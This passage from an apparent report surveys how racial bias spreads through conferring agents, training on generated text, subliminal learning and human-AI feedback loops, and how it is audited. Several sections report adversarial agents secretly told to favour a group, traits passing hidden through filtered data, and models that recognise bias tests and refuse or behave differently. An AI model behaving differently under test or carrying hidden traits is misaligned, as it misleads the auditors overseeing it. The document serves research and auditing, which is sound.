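An agent's memory can preserve a bias within one system. Bias also spreads, because other agents read what an agent writes, developers train new models on it, and people act on it. These agents, models and people may then pass the bias on, sometimes in a stronger form.

### Agents that confer

Suppose the delivery company replaces its single hiring agent with four. Each one posts a recommendation with its reasons, reads the others' posts, and revises its own recommendation. The company might hope the agents would catch one another's mistakes, as members of a hiring panel sometimes do.

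Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Cost of Intelligence*, tested a similar arrangement on three collections of questions about stereotypes. One question describes an office outing for drinks and asks who got really drunk. Two of the three possible answers rely on a stereotype, and the correct answer is always that nobody can tell. Four agents running on the same language model first answered alone, then spent up to four rounds reading one another's answers and reasons.

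The researchers told some agents to speak for the social groups in the question, some to speak for other groups, and some to speak for no group. They also told the agents to cooperate, to debate, or to compete on behalf of their group. The table gives the percentage of conversations in one collection, BBQ, that ended without a stereotyped answer from any agent:

| Model and instructions | Agents speak for groups in the question | Agents speak for other groups | Agents speak for no group |
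|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, one agent alone | 86.4 | 91.7 | 93.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, cooperating | 84.3 | 90.4 | 93.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, debating | 77.6 | 88.0 | 92.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, competing | 26.7 | 71.8 | 86.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, one agent alone | 49.9 | 63.5 | 66.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, cooperating | 40.6 | 55.9 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, debating | 43.8 | 57.0 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, competing | 17.7 | 37.9 | 53.2 |

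Competition did by far the most damage. Part of the fall to 26.7% occurred because the competing agents were following instructions to advocate their own group's answer. But competition also made results worse when the agents represented no group.

The smaller gaps between one agent and four are harder to interpret, because a single stereotyped answer makes the whole conversation count as stereotyped, and four agents have four chances to give one. If each agent avoided stereotypes 86.4% of the time and they erred independently, all four would avoid them in 56% of conversations. The cooperating agents avoided them in 84.3%, so these figures are weak evidence that cooperation made GPT-4.1-mini more biased.

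#### The first exchange

Nguyen and colleagues also tracked how stereotyped answers appeared and spread from round to round. In the worst settings, a stereotype newly appeared in up to 70% of conversations, more than 80% of agents adopted one that had already appeared, and the number of biased agents more than tripled. Agents introduced and copied stereotypes most often in the first exchange, and both behaviors then fell quickly. Agents seldom gave up a stereotyped answer later, so the early agreement lasted.

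The researchers think agents converge quickly because they already share many stereotypes. For example, agents speaking for Asian groups and agents speaking for Western groups both associated Africans with poverty. This overlap makes four copies of one model a poor substitute for four independent opinions. Where their stereotypes differed, the agents defended their own versions. Those speaking for Asian groups more often linked organised crime to Korean men, while those speaking for Western groups more often linked it to Italian men.

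Some of the new stereotypes may have little to do with conversation, because a model asked the same question twice can change its answer without any input from other agents. Having agents reconsider alone for the same number of rounds would show how much of the first-round peak comes from reading other agents' answers.

The experiment shows that agents pass on stereotypes in general, and its examples include ethnic stereotypes. Three of BBQ's eleven categories involve race, but the published results pool them with categories such as age, religion and disability, so there is no separate rate for race.

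#### What slowed the spread

Removing the agents' group identities reduced stereotyping in nearly every setting, and so did replacing competition with cooperation or debate. Letting agents see fewer answers also helped. With five cooperating agents that represented the groups in the question, Llama-3.1-70B avoided stereotypes in 70.7% of conversations when every agent saw all the answers and in 83.9% when the agents formed a chain. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 81.8% and 86.9%.

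Nguyen and colleagues then secretly instructed some of the agents to favour a particular group regardless of the evidence. With only two of 16 agents compromised, a system built on Llama-3.1-8B did noticeably worse, while one built on GPT-4o-mini stayed fairly stable. Adding more neutral agents worked better as a defence than warning the agents about manipulation or giving them a stored example of a refusal. But for Llama-3.1-8B, no defence raised the share of conversations without stereotypes above 6%.

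### Models that train on other models' output

Conversation spreads a bias only among the agents taking part. If developers use the resulting text to train a new model, the bias can reach everyone who uses that model.

Suppose a language model writes short profiles of successful dispatchers, and the next model trains on those profiles alone. In the original profiles, which people wrote, 60% of the dispatchers have white-sounding names. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how closely the model keeps to the proportions it has learned. At *T* = 1 it writes a white-sounding name 60% of the time. At lower temperatures it favours the more common option:

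new odds = (old odds)^(1/*T*)

Developers often lower the sampling temperature to make the text more predictable. At *T* = 0.8, odds of 1.5 (60% to 40%) become 1.5^1.25, or about 1.66, which raises the larger share from 60% to 62%. A model trained on this text learns the 62% share, and sampling from it at the same temperature raises the share again.

| Round of retraining | *T* = 1 | *T* = 0.8 | *T* = 0.8, half the profiles always human |
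|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 60% | 62% | 61% |
| 2 | 60% | 65% | 62% |
| 3 | 60% | 69% | 62% |
| 4 | 60% | 73% | 63% |
| 5 | 60% | 78% | 63% |

At *T* = 1 the bias persists without growing, apart from random drift. At *T* = 0.8 it grows faster every round, although nobody adds prejudice after the start. Keeping half of the original profiles stops the growth at about 63%, but it can't bring the share below the 60% in the human text.

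This arithmetic agrees with *Data Feedback Loops*, which found that the growth of bias depends closely on whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) called the general process "model-induced distribution shifts". Earlier models' outputs pollute later training sets, and bias can grow from one generation of models to the next.

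#### Five rounds of biographies

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) followed the process in a language model. They trained a small version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human-written biographies that covered 28 professions equally. The model then completed each biography from its opening words, and the researchers trained it on the results. They repeated this for five rounds.

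After each round, the model read biographies written by people and chose between the right profession and a similar one, such as nurse or physician. The researchers scored how unequally it recognised men and women in the same profession, with 0 meaning no difference. The score rose from 13.18 before the first round to 20.37 after the fourth, and ended at 19.38. The changes followed stereotypes, as the model became relatively better at recognising female nurses and male professors.

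The bias score grew less when each round restarted from an earlier model, so that only the generated text carried over, than when the same model kept training on its own output. With restarts, the score peaked at 18.34 and ended at 17.92, so bias can pass through generated text alone.

The results were less consistent when the model wrote whole biographies from three examples instead of completing existing ones. Without restarts, the gap score rose to 18.82 in two rounds and then fell to 13.45, close to where it began. By then the model scored about 25% on a general knowledge test, no better than guessing, so the lower gap score was not a recovery. With restarts, the model kept more of its abilities, and the gap score ended at 18.90.

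Proskurina and colleagues warn that bias can grow before a developer notices anything wrong. In the main experiment, the bias score rose to 15.84 after one round while general knowledge hardly changed. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, improved from 16.07 to 10.55 over the five rounds. But the researchers calculated it on each round's training text, which the model had written, so the improvement may only mean that the text had become easier to predict.

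The study measured gender bias, not racial bias, and used one very small model. The arithmetic does not depend on gender, so a racial association could grow in the same way, but this is an inference. The first training run, on human biographies, had also raised the gap from 10.32 to 13.18, so generated text was not the only source of the bias.

#### Traits carried by unrelated data

Developers who know that a model is biased might delete every text it generated that mentions a group, then train another model on the rest. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) shows that a trait can pass to the second model despite this kind of filtering.

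Researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue sequences of random-looking numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything other than numbers, then trained a "student" model on the rest, a process called distillation. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more often than it had before the training. A teacher that behaved harmfully could also pass on that tendency.

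The instruction about owls slightly changes the probability of each number, even though the numbers look meaningless. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) proved that, given enough unfiltered data, no other instruction explains the teacher's replies as well as the one that produced them. A student that starts as a copy of the teacher can therefore predict the numbers better by moving towards the state the instruction created, which includes a liking for owls.

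Researchers spent much of 2026 disputing when this works:

- **The kind of training.** *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to low-rank adapters, small add-ons that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged. But Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, also produced it by training all of a model's parameters. They had changed the teacher's internal activity directly instead of giving it an instruction.
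- **The model.** Morgulis and Hewitt found that an instructed teacher had a meaningful effect in only one of four models. Changing the teacher's activity worked in all four.
- **Limits on how far the student can change.** After 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest adapter named the cat 87% of the time, according to Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. A student that could change all its parameters did so 3% of the time. Penalties meant to keep a student close to its starting point also strengthened the effect.
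- **The amount of data.** More distinct examples strengthened the effect, while repeating a small set did not. With enough data, even students that could change every parameter picked up the preference.
- **A shared starting point.** *Subliminal Learning* reports the effect only when teacher and student share a base model. Feng and colleagues did find some transfer between different base models, but it was weak.

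The last condition gives more protection to a company that distils from someone else's model than to a company that trains each new version of its own model on text from the previous version.

The transfer of racial bias by this route is inferred from experiments on other traits. The standard experiments use favourite animals. The tested trait closest to a social group is a preference for Catholicism, which Feng and colleagues used in a related test called phantom transfer. In that test, a teacher model with a particular preference answered ordinary requests, and a filter removed every answer that referred to what it preferred. Later work found that the remaining answers often still contain traces that a careful reader can spot, so this transfer may be less hidden than transfer through numbers.

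Racial bias may transfer less easily than a love of owls. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that the traits they tested were simple, Nature Asia reports. A hiring model's racial bias may consist of many small differences that depend on the job, the name and the rest of the application. Morgulis and Hewitt transferred whole statements, such as "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple", but the student model still gave them a low probability. For now, stereotypes in unfiltered generated text are a greater risk for developers than this kind of transfer.

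Hu and colleagues also offer a way to interrupt the transfer. Their method searches for the instruction that makes a set of training data most probable and has the model put that instruction into words. It identified the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. It could also identify the animal in data that had failed to influence a student model, so a developer could use it to check data before training. The tests again involved simple preferences, and a bias that takes many sentences to describe may be harder to recover.

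### People who learn from biased systems

People's judgements shape the data that systems learn from, so a system that changes those judgements can affect later systems even if none of them trains on its output. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), Glickman and Sharot studied this through experiments with 1,401 participants.

In the first, 50 people glimpsed sets of 12 faces and said whether the average expression was sadder or happier. Half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers, and it answered "sad" for 65% of new sets.

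They then trained it on other labels to find out why the bias had grown. The figures are percentage points above an even split:

| Training labels | Excess of "sad" in the labels | Excess of "sad" in the network's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 1 |
| Correct, with 3% switched to "sad" | 3 | 3 |
| People's answers | 3 | 15 |
| Random, with slightly more "sad" | 3 | 50 |

The more inconsistent the labels were, the more the bias grew. If labels have nothing to do with the faces and 53% of them are "sad", the most accurate strategy is to answer "sad" every time. Similarly, if managers often disagree about equally qualified applicants but lean slightly towards white ones, a program trained on their decisions could learn to always choose the white applicant, because that best predicts what the managers will do.

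#### Learning the network's bias

Another 50 people judged 300 sets of faces. For each set, they answered, saw the network's answer, and could then change their own. When the answers differed, they changed theirs about a third of the time. More importantly, their first answers also shifted, from 49.9% "sad" before they saw any of the network's answers to 61.4% in the last block of trials.

People who saw other people's answers instead did not become measurably more biased, partly because those answers were less biased than the network's and partly because of what participants believed about the source. Participants ended at 55.3% when the researchers presented the network as a person, and at 54.6% when they presented human answers as coming from AI.

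A second experiment showed that the influence can also make people more accurate. In it, 120 people estimated how many dots were moving to the right. An accurate program reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, even though they gave their own estimate before seeing the program's. A biased program shifted their estimates toward its bias. The two programs had equally strong effects, but participants thought the biased one had influenced them less.

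#### Images of financial managers

Glickman and Sharot then turned to race and gender. They asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, for photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed white men. In an experiment, 100 people repeatedly saw six faces and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. Between two rounds of this task, one group viewed the generated images, three at a time for a second and a half, while a control group viewed abstract patterns.

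| Person chosen | Before the images | After the images |
|---|---|---|
| White man | 32.4% | 38.2% |
| White woman | 14.9% | 14.4% |
| Asian woman | 20.2% | 17.1% |
| Black man | 6.6% | 5.6% |
| Black woman | 11.1% | 10.1% |

The share for Asian men hardly changed. In the control group, the share for white men fell slightly, from 28.4% to 27.3%.

White men gained from both their race and their gender, so the combined share of white men and women gives a rough estimate of the effect of race. That share rose from 47.3% to 52.6%, while in the control group it fell from 44.1% to 42.6%.

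The experiment is direct evidence that generated images can change a racial judgement, at least briefly. Participants made their second set of choices soon after seeing the images, and Glickman and Sharot don't know how long the effect lasts. Some people may also have taken the images as a hint about which answers the researchers wanted. Judging who looks like a financial manager is also different from deciding whom to hire.

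#### Reviewing a biased shortlist

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested hiring choices in *No Thoughts Just AI*. Their results cover 1,526 shortlists made by 528 Americans for 16 jobs, eight with high pay and status and eight with low. Participants had four minutes to pick three of five male candidates. Two white candidates and two Black, Asian or Hispanic candidates had equally good résumés, while the fifth was plainly unqualified. Names and membership of student or cultural associations signalled race.

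Participants chose first without advice, then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate levels came from tests of how real language models rank résumés, and the researchers also reversed them. Because people had to pick three, those who avoided the unqualified candidate had to favour one racial group. The table shows how often the AI and the participants favoured white candidates:

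| Advice | AI, high-status jobs | People, high-status jobs | AI, low-status jobs | People, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderately favours white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderately favours the others | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Always favours white candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
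| Always favours the others | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

When the AI's advice was moderately biased, people's choices were statistically indistinguishable from it. They corrected the bias by a statistically significant amount only when it was total, and then by 9 to 15 percentage points. A reviewer who chose evenly between the groups would have corrected it by 50 points, so people removed roughly a fifth to a third of the bias. They followed advice against white candidates about as closely as advice favouring white candidates, which suggests they were deferring to the AI more than acting on their own prejudice.

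The advice influenced even participants who rated it as poor. When it always favoured non-white candidates, these participants were 44.6 percentage points less likely to prefer white candidates for high-status jobs. Measured racial attitudes, hiring experience and familiarity with AI in hiring did not help predict who followed the advice. Taking an implicit association test beforehand seemed to increase the selection of candidates who went against the stereotype for the job by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

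The study's design made the AI's advice unusually easy to follow. The four qualified candidates were equally good, so people lost nothing by following it and had little else to break the tie. Each person also saw only one shortlist of each kind. An AI could recommend two white candidates out of five people by chance, but a recruiter who saw the same pattern in 50 shortlists might become suspicious. Aylin Caliskan, the study's senior author, explains in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that real hiring data is almost impossible to get. It is still unknown how often professional recruiters would overrule a biased system when following it would mean losing a better candidate.

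Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules requiring a human in the loop fall short. The evidence supports this when the reviewer sees the system's recommendation before deciding and the candidates are closely matched. Asking reviewers to decide first would remove the recommendation's immediate influence. But Glickman and Sharot's participants also answered before seeing the network's advice, and after enough trials it had changed their first answers. Correcting the system would be safer, especially since accurate advice improved people's judgement.

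Neither study trained a new system on the influenced choices. The delivery company would do this if it used each year's hiring decisions to train the next version of the software. Based on Wilson and colleagues' figures for high-status jobs, if the software favoured white applicants in 74% of shortlists, reviewers would favour them in 75%. The next version would learn from those decisions as if the reviewers had made them independently.

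## How racial bias is detected

Before the delivery company trains new software on last year's hiring decisions, it should find out whether race affected them. This requires comparing how different applicants were treated, because there is usually a plausible reason for rejecting any one of them. When testing a system, a tester can compare its decisions, the text it writes, the reasoning it produces before answering, or the activity inside the model. A system that passes one of these tests may fail another.

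### Paired tests of decisions

A paired test gives a system two cases that are identical except for race or a proxy, then compares the results. Matched-guise probing varies the dialect, and hiring audits usually vary the name on a résumé, as economists do when they test human employers. In one such test of employers, Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to large American companies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points in that experiment. An audit of software should therefore be able to detect a gap of about 2 points.

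That takes a lot of cases. Suppose the software selects about half of all applicants, and a tester compares a group of white applicants with an unrelated group of Black applicants. The number needed in each group is

cases per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two selection rates. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5% when there is no real gap, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap that does exist. For rates of 51% and 49%, the test needs about 9,800 applicants per group. With 500 per group, it could reliably detect only gaps of about 9 points or more.

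Pairing can reduce this number because unrelated applicants differ in experience, education and much else, and those differences hide a small effect of race. Two copies of one résumé usually get the same decision. Only the pairs that get different decisions reveal anything about race, so the formula becomes

pairs needed ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (share of pairs with different decisions) / (gap)²

If 5.8% of pairs get different decisions, a tester needs about 1,140 pairs to detect a 2-percentage-point gap. If the two decisions in a pair were as unrelated as two coin tosses, half the pairs would differ, and the tester would need 9,800 pairs, which is as large a sample as a test without pairing would need.

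The figure of 5.8% comes from an audit by Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* They gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of invented applicants for real American job postings. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to inviting each applicant to a phone interview. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, accepted only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. The gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. To check that this wasn't chance, the researchers used McNemar's test:

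χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

If the model treated both names alike, a value above 3.84 would occur only 5% of the time. Each posting supplied four pairs, so the pairs were not fully independent, but the result held when the researchers counted each posting as a single observation.

### Why résumé audits disagree

In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan published an audit of three embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers. Résumés were ranked by how closely their numbers matched those of a job description, and those with white names ranked significantly higher in 85% of the tests. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) cites the audit among several studies in which models often ranked white names above Black ones.

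Gao and colleagues found the opposite in many newer models. These are some of their gaps, with a plus sign where the model favoured white names:

| Model | Released | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | −0.16 (may be chance) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (may be chance) |

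Favouring either Black or white names is racial bias. Of the 13 models released since 2024, nine significantly favoured Black names and none significantly favoured white ones. Two of the nine results were no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing 14 models.

Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in how developers train models after pretraining. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it, and only one of their models dates from before 2024. Differences in this training could also explain part of the disagreement with Wilson and Caliskan, since embedding models typically don't get the training that teaches chatbots to avoid prejudice.

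The measured bias also depends on the task and the prompt, so a result from one prompt is weak evidence about a company that uses another. Gao and colleagues required a one-word answer and turned off reasoning in models that normally reason first. Keita and colleagues cite a study in which acceptance rates shifted across 820 versions of a prompt, and another in which a GPT model gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones. Realistic details about the employer can also produce a gap that a prompt without them doesn't.

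To get closer to real applications, Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The versions differed in names, pronouns, memberships, languages and descriptive words. Five models estimated a salary, recommended jobs and wrote a short assessment, first as an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior one. In both roles, every model's average salary estimate was 1% to 3% higher for men than for women. Differences by race were less consistent across models.

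The researchers also tested the cues by asking four models to identify the group in a sample of the résumés. The models recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time, but the Native American versions only 48% of the time and the white versions 8%. For the white versions, they mostly answered that they couldn't tell. Comparing another group's résumés with the "white" ones is therefore closer to comparing them with résumés of unknown race.

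A test that compares only Black and white names can miss the effect of including a name at all. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) avoids this problem by adding résumés without names. One Gemini model gave an underqualified applicant a lower score with a Black, Hispanic or white name than with no name. None of these name tests rules out covert bias based on dialect. A model that slightly favours "Jamal" could still mark down a cover letter written in African American English.

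### Questions with a stereotyped answer

Many systems write answers instead of choosing applicants, and the best-known bias test for them is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA. Alicia Parrish and colleagues introduced it in 2022, and Nguyen and colleagues used it on their conferring agents. Each item has a short version, which doesn't give enough information to answer the question, and a long version, which adds the missing information. For example, the short version might ask whether Jamal or Greg took money from a shop, and the long version might add that a camera recorded Greg taking it.

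The score counts which way the model leans when it names somebody:

lean = 2 × (answers that fit the stereotype / answers that name a person) − 1

A lean of 1 means that every answer other than "can't tell" fits the stereotype, and 0 means an even split. For the short versions, the benchmark multiplies the lean by the share of wrong answers. Suppose a model answers 100 short questions and correctly answers "can't tell" 90 times. Of the other ten answers, eight fit the stereotype and two go against it. The lean is 0.6, so the score is 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.06. A model with the same lean but 50 wrong answers would score 0.30. The long versions are needed because a model that always answered "can't tell" would otherwise look perfect.

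Leading models get nearly perfect scores on BBQ. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 answers 99.7% of its questions correctly. This shows that the model declines to guess when "can't tell" is one of the options. When asked for a story, the model has no such option and has to give its characters a job, a home and a background.

### Stereotypes in free stories

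Le Jeune and colleagues had 23 models write such stories in ten languages. Each prompt specified one of 79 traits for the main character, such as being an immigrant, and one of 36 situations, such as going to a job interview. The model generated all the other details. The combinations produced 2,844 stories per model in each language, or about 650,000 in all. Three language models then extracted the character's other traits from each story.

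No single story proves anything, since some bankers are Jewish and some farmers are African. The researchers looked for combinations that came up too often:

lift = (share of characters with trait B when the prompt specified trait A) / (share with trait B in all stories)

If 2% of all characters were Jewish but 6% of those in finance were, the lift would be 3 (6% divided by 2%). The researchers kept combinations that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2, which left 1,580. They then asked 247 people in Britain whether each combination reinforced a harmful stereotype.

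Each of the 23 models produced between 20 and 45 associations that raters judged harmful, and more capable models did no better. When the prompt gave a character a job in business, finance or law, 12 of the models made that character Jewish disproportionately often. Three models linked low income to people from sub-Saharan Africa. About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in no more than two languages, so a test in English alone would miss many of them. In English, for example, the models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as less educated.

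*StereoTales* records geographic origin, religion and immigration status but not race, so Black and white Americans both count as North American. It therefore cannot directly detect stereotypes about Black Americans, though it can detect those about Africans.

The count of harmful associations is also rough, because only about eight people rated each one. On average, they rated the link between living in a city and having no children as more harmful than the link between finance and being Jewish. Replacing the raters with language models would create a different problem. The 23 models' ratings broadly agreed with people's but underestimated the harm of stereotypes about religion and immigration status.

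### Counting reasoning steps

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering. Lee and Lai (2025) measured the length of these steps in tokens (word fragments) in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2026. Calvin Lai explains in *When AI Hesitates* (2026) that the token count stands in for the reaction times in the Implicit Association Test.

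The model gets a rule, such as to always sort white names as "pleasant" and Black names as "unpleasant", and then has to sort one name, for instance "Jamal". The other half of the test reverses the rule. Both tasks are trivial, and the right answer in each is to follow the rule. Lee and Lai ran ten such tests, three of them about race, with 20 wordings of the prompt.

The table shows the preprint's effect sizes, which are differences in reasoning length measured in standard deviations. A positive number means the model reasoned longer when the rule went against the stereotype.

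| Model | Three race tests | Flowers and insects |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.72, 0.64, 0.65 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.12, 0.21, 0.09 | 0.72 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.09, 0.19, 0.06 | 1.02 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 0.15, 0.30, 0.43 | 1.45 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.32, −0.45, −0.43 | 0.24 |

In the first race test, o3-mini used 522 tokens on average when the rule contradicted the stereotype and 330 when it matched it. DeepSeek-R1's averages were 230 and 222. The third race result for DeepSeek-R1 and for gpt-oss-20b could easily be due to chance.

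#### Prejudice, difficulty or correction?

The last column gives the best reason not to read these numbers as a measure of prejudice. It shows that every model also reasoned longer when it had to sort flowers as unpleasant and insects as pleasant, and for the four models with positive race effects, this difference was larger than any of those effects. A simpler explanation is that a rule is harder to follow when it conflicts with what the model has learned. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation with its finding that reasoning models form an immediate guess about an answer and tend to reason excessively when later steps contradict it.

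"Jamal" and "unpleasant" are easier for a model to pair only because it has learned to associate them, much as word embeddings do. A test that measures how easily a model pairs words therefore detects learned associations, but it doesn't show that they affect decisions about salaries or interviews.

Extra reasoning could also be an effort to correct a stereotype. Claude reasoned longer when the rule agreed with the racial stereotype, and its reasoning often discussed bias. But it mentioned the Implicit Association Test far more often when the rule went against the stereotype, so talking about the test doesn't explain the extra length.

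Other experiments have tested whether reasoning reduces bias in the answer itself. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, had models match words to social groups and scored the results from −1 to 1, where 1 is fully stereotyped. Across 15 stereotypes, switching on reasoning cut Claude Opus 4.1's average from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.13, against 0.41 for GPT-4.1, though the two may differ in ways other than reasoning. Scores for Gemini and Llama hardly changed with reasoning. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, found no significant reduction from reasoning across ten models. They also found that models with stronger implicit associations made more discriminatory choices in medical scenarios.

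Reasoning can therefore accompany correction of bias in some models, but its length doesn't show which ones. Reading the reasoning isn't enough to identify them either. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) reports that models asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X sometimes argue for "yes" both times. In such cases, the written argument justifies an answer the model was already inclined to give. A more direct test would count reasoning tokens during real decisions, such as setting salaries for Jamal and Greg, and check whether a difference in length comes with a difference in pay.

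### Looking inside the model

A probe is a small program that learns to predict something from a model's internal activity, the numbers the model computes as it reads. A tester could record a model's activity while it reads 1,000 applications, train a probe to predict which race each name suggests, and test it on new applications. If the probe is right 95% of the time, the model's activity contains information about race.

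Finding that a model contains information about race doesn't show that the model uses it to make decisions. A model trained on a lot of English text will have learned that "Jamal" is more common among Black Americans, which helps it answer questions about names. It might not use this information when it sets a salary.

To test whether a model uses information about race, the tester has to change the model's internal activity and see whether its decision changes. Suppose the model offers Jamal $46,000 and Greg, with the same résumé, $48,000. For Jamal, the tester changes the numbers that the probe relies on to match those for a white name, and leaves the rest alone. If Jamal's offer rises to $48,000, the information about race probably lowered the original offer.

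If editing the representation of race that a probe found doesn't change the model's offer, the model may still be using race, because it can hold the same information in a form the probe missed. A change in the offer can also mislead, because the edit may have altered something correlated with race, such as neighbourhood. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders have only for open-weight models. Probes are therefore more useful for finding the cause of a racial gap in offers than for showing that one exists.

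### Auditing a deployed agent

An agent is harder to test than a model that answers one question. It acts through tools, its memory grows, and its makers can replace the model underneath it. An audit of the delivery company's agent could go like this:

1. Copy the agent with its memory, instructions and model version, and connect the copy to dummy tools so that it can't email real people. Restore the copy to its original state before every case.
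2. Give the copy pairs of applications that differ only in the name, then pairs that differ only in dialect, postcode or memberships. Include a version without any of these cues.
3. Run each pair once with the agent's real memory and once with an empty one.
4. Record every search, summary and message as well as the final decision.
5. Repeat the audit after any change to the model, instructions or tools, and at regular intervals even if nobody has changed anything.

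If the copy isn't restored between applications, the agent might save the first and retrieve it while judging the second. Testing the working agent would be worse, since invented applicants could end up in the memory it consults about real ones. Making the memory read-only, as Ma and colleagues did, would also prevent both problems, but a disposable copy that can still save memories lets the company simulate a month of work and check whether a racial gap grows as the memory fills.

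Running each pair with and without memory helps locate the cause. If the copy offers Greg and Jamal $48,000 each with an empty memory, but offers Jamal only $46,000 with the real one, something in memory is causing the gap. The company can then delete the retrieved notes one at a time until the gap disappears. If Jamal's offer is already $47,000 with an empty memory, about half of the gap comes from the model or its instructions, and cleaning the memory won't remove that part.

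Recording the agent's steps can reveal unequal treatment that doesn't show in the final decision. The agent might invite both men to an interview but search the web for a criminal record only in Jamal's case. It might also write a less enthusiastic summary of his résumé for a manager to read. *Bias in the Tails* looks for bias in such summaries because averages over final outcomes can miss effects that are rare but severe.

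Gao and colleagues' results show why the audit has to be repeated when the model changes. A company that moved from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o-mini and then to GPT-5.4-mini would have had a gap favouring white names, then one favouring Black names, then none that the audit could detect. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, and the European Union's AI Act requires continuing monitoring of recruitment systems.

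Frequent testing produces false alarms, however. A company that runs 20 tests at the 5% level should expect about one significant result even if its agent treats everyone alike. It can set a stricter threshold, which requires more pairs, or retest any positive result on new applications before acting on it.

### Models that recognise a test

All of these methods assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as in deployment. In Lee and Lai's study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet named the Implicit Association Test in its reasoning for 16% of its answers, although the prompts didn't mention the test. It also refused about a fifth of the requests. Nearly all of these refusals were in the race tests, and 84% came when the rule agreed with the stereotype. OpenAI's o3-mini refused less often, but 85% of its refusals came when the rule went against the stereotype.

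A model that detects a test of racial bias may process the applications more carefully than it would ordinary ones. Published tests such as BBQ carry an extra risk because their questions and answers may be in the training data. The delivery company would do better to write its own applications, keep them private, use its normal instructions and scatter the two applications in each pair among routine cases. It can also compare the copy's behaviour with logs of the agent's real work. These precautions make the model less likely to recognise the test, but a capable model may still detect that an applicant is invented.

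### Groups that audits leave out

An audit detects bias only against the groups it includes. Keita and colleagues note that studies of language models in hiring usually compare white, Black, Hispanic and sometimes Asian applicants. They added Arab applicants because field experiments had found that human employers discriminate against them. The study's other groups follow US federal categories, which don't fit countries such as Brazil.

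The proxies also differ between countries. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) adapts the association test to Straattaal, a variety of Dutch whose name means "street language". The adapted test measures how strongly people associate Straattaal words with speakers from a migration background and standard Dutch words with everyone else, an association that no test built on AAE would detect.

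A bias test has to use names, dialects and stereotypes from the country where the system works, so translating an American test isn't enough. A delivery company in Amsterdam could run Gao and colleagues' audit, find no gap between Black and white American names, and still have an agent that turns down applicants with Moroccan names.

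## How racial bias is reduced

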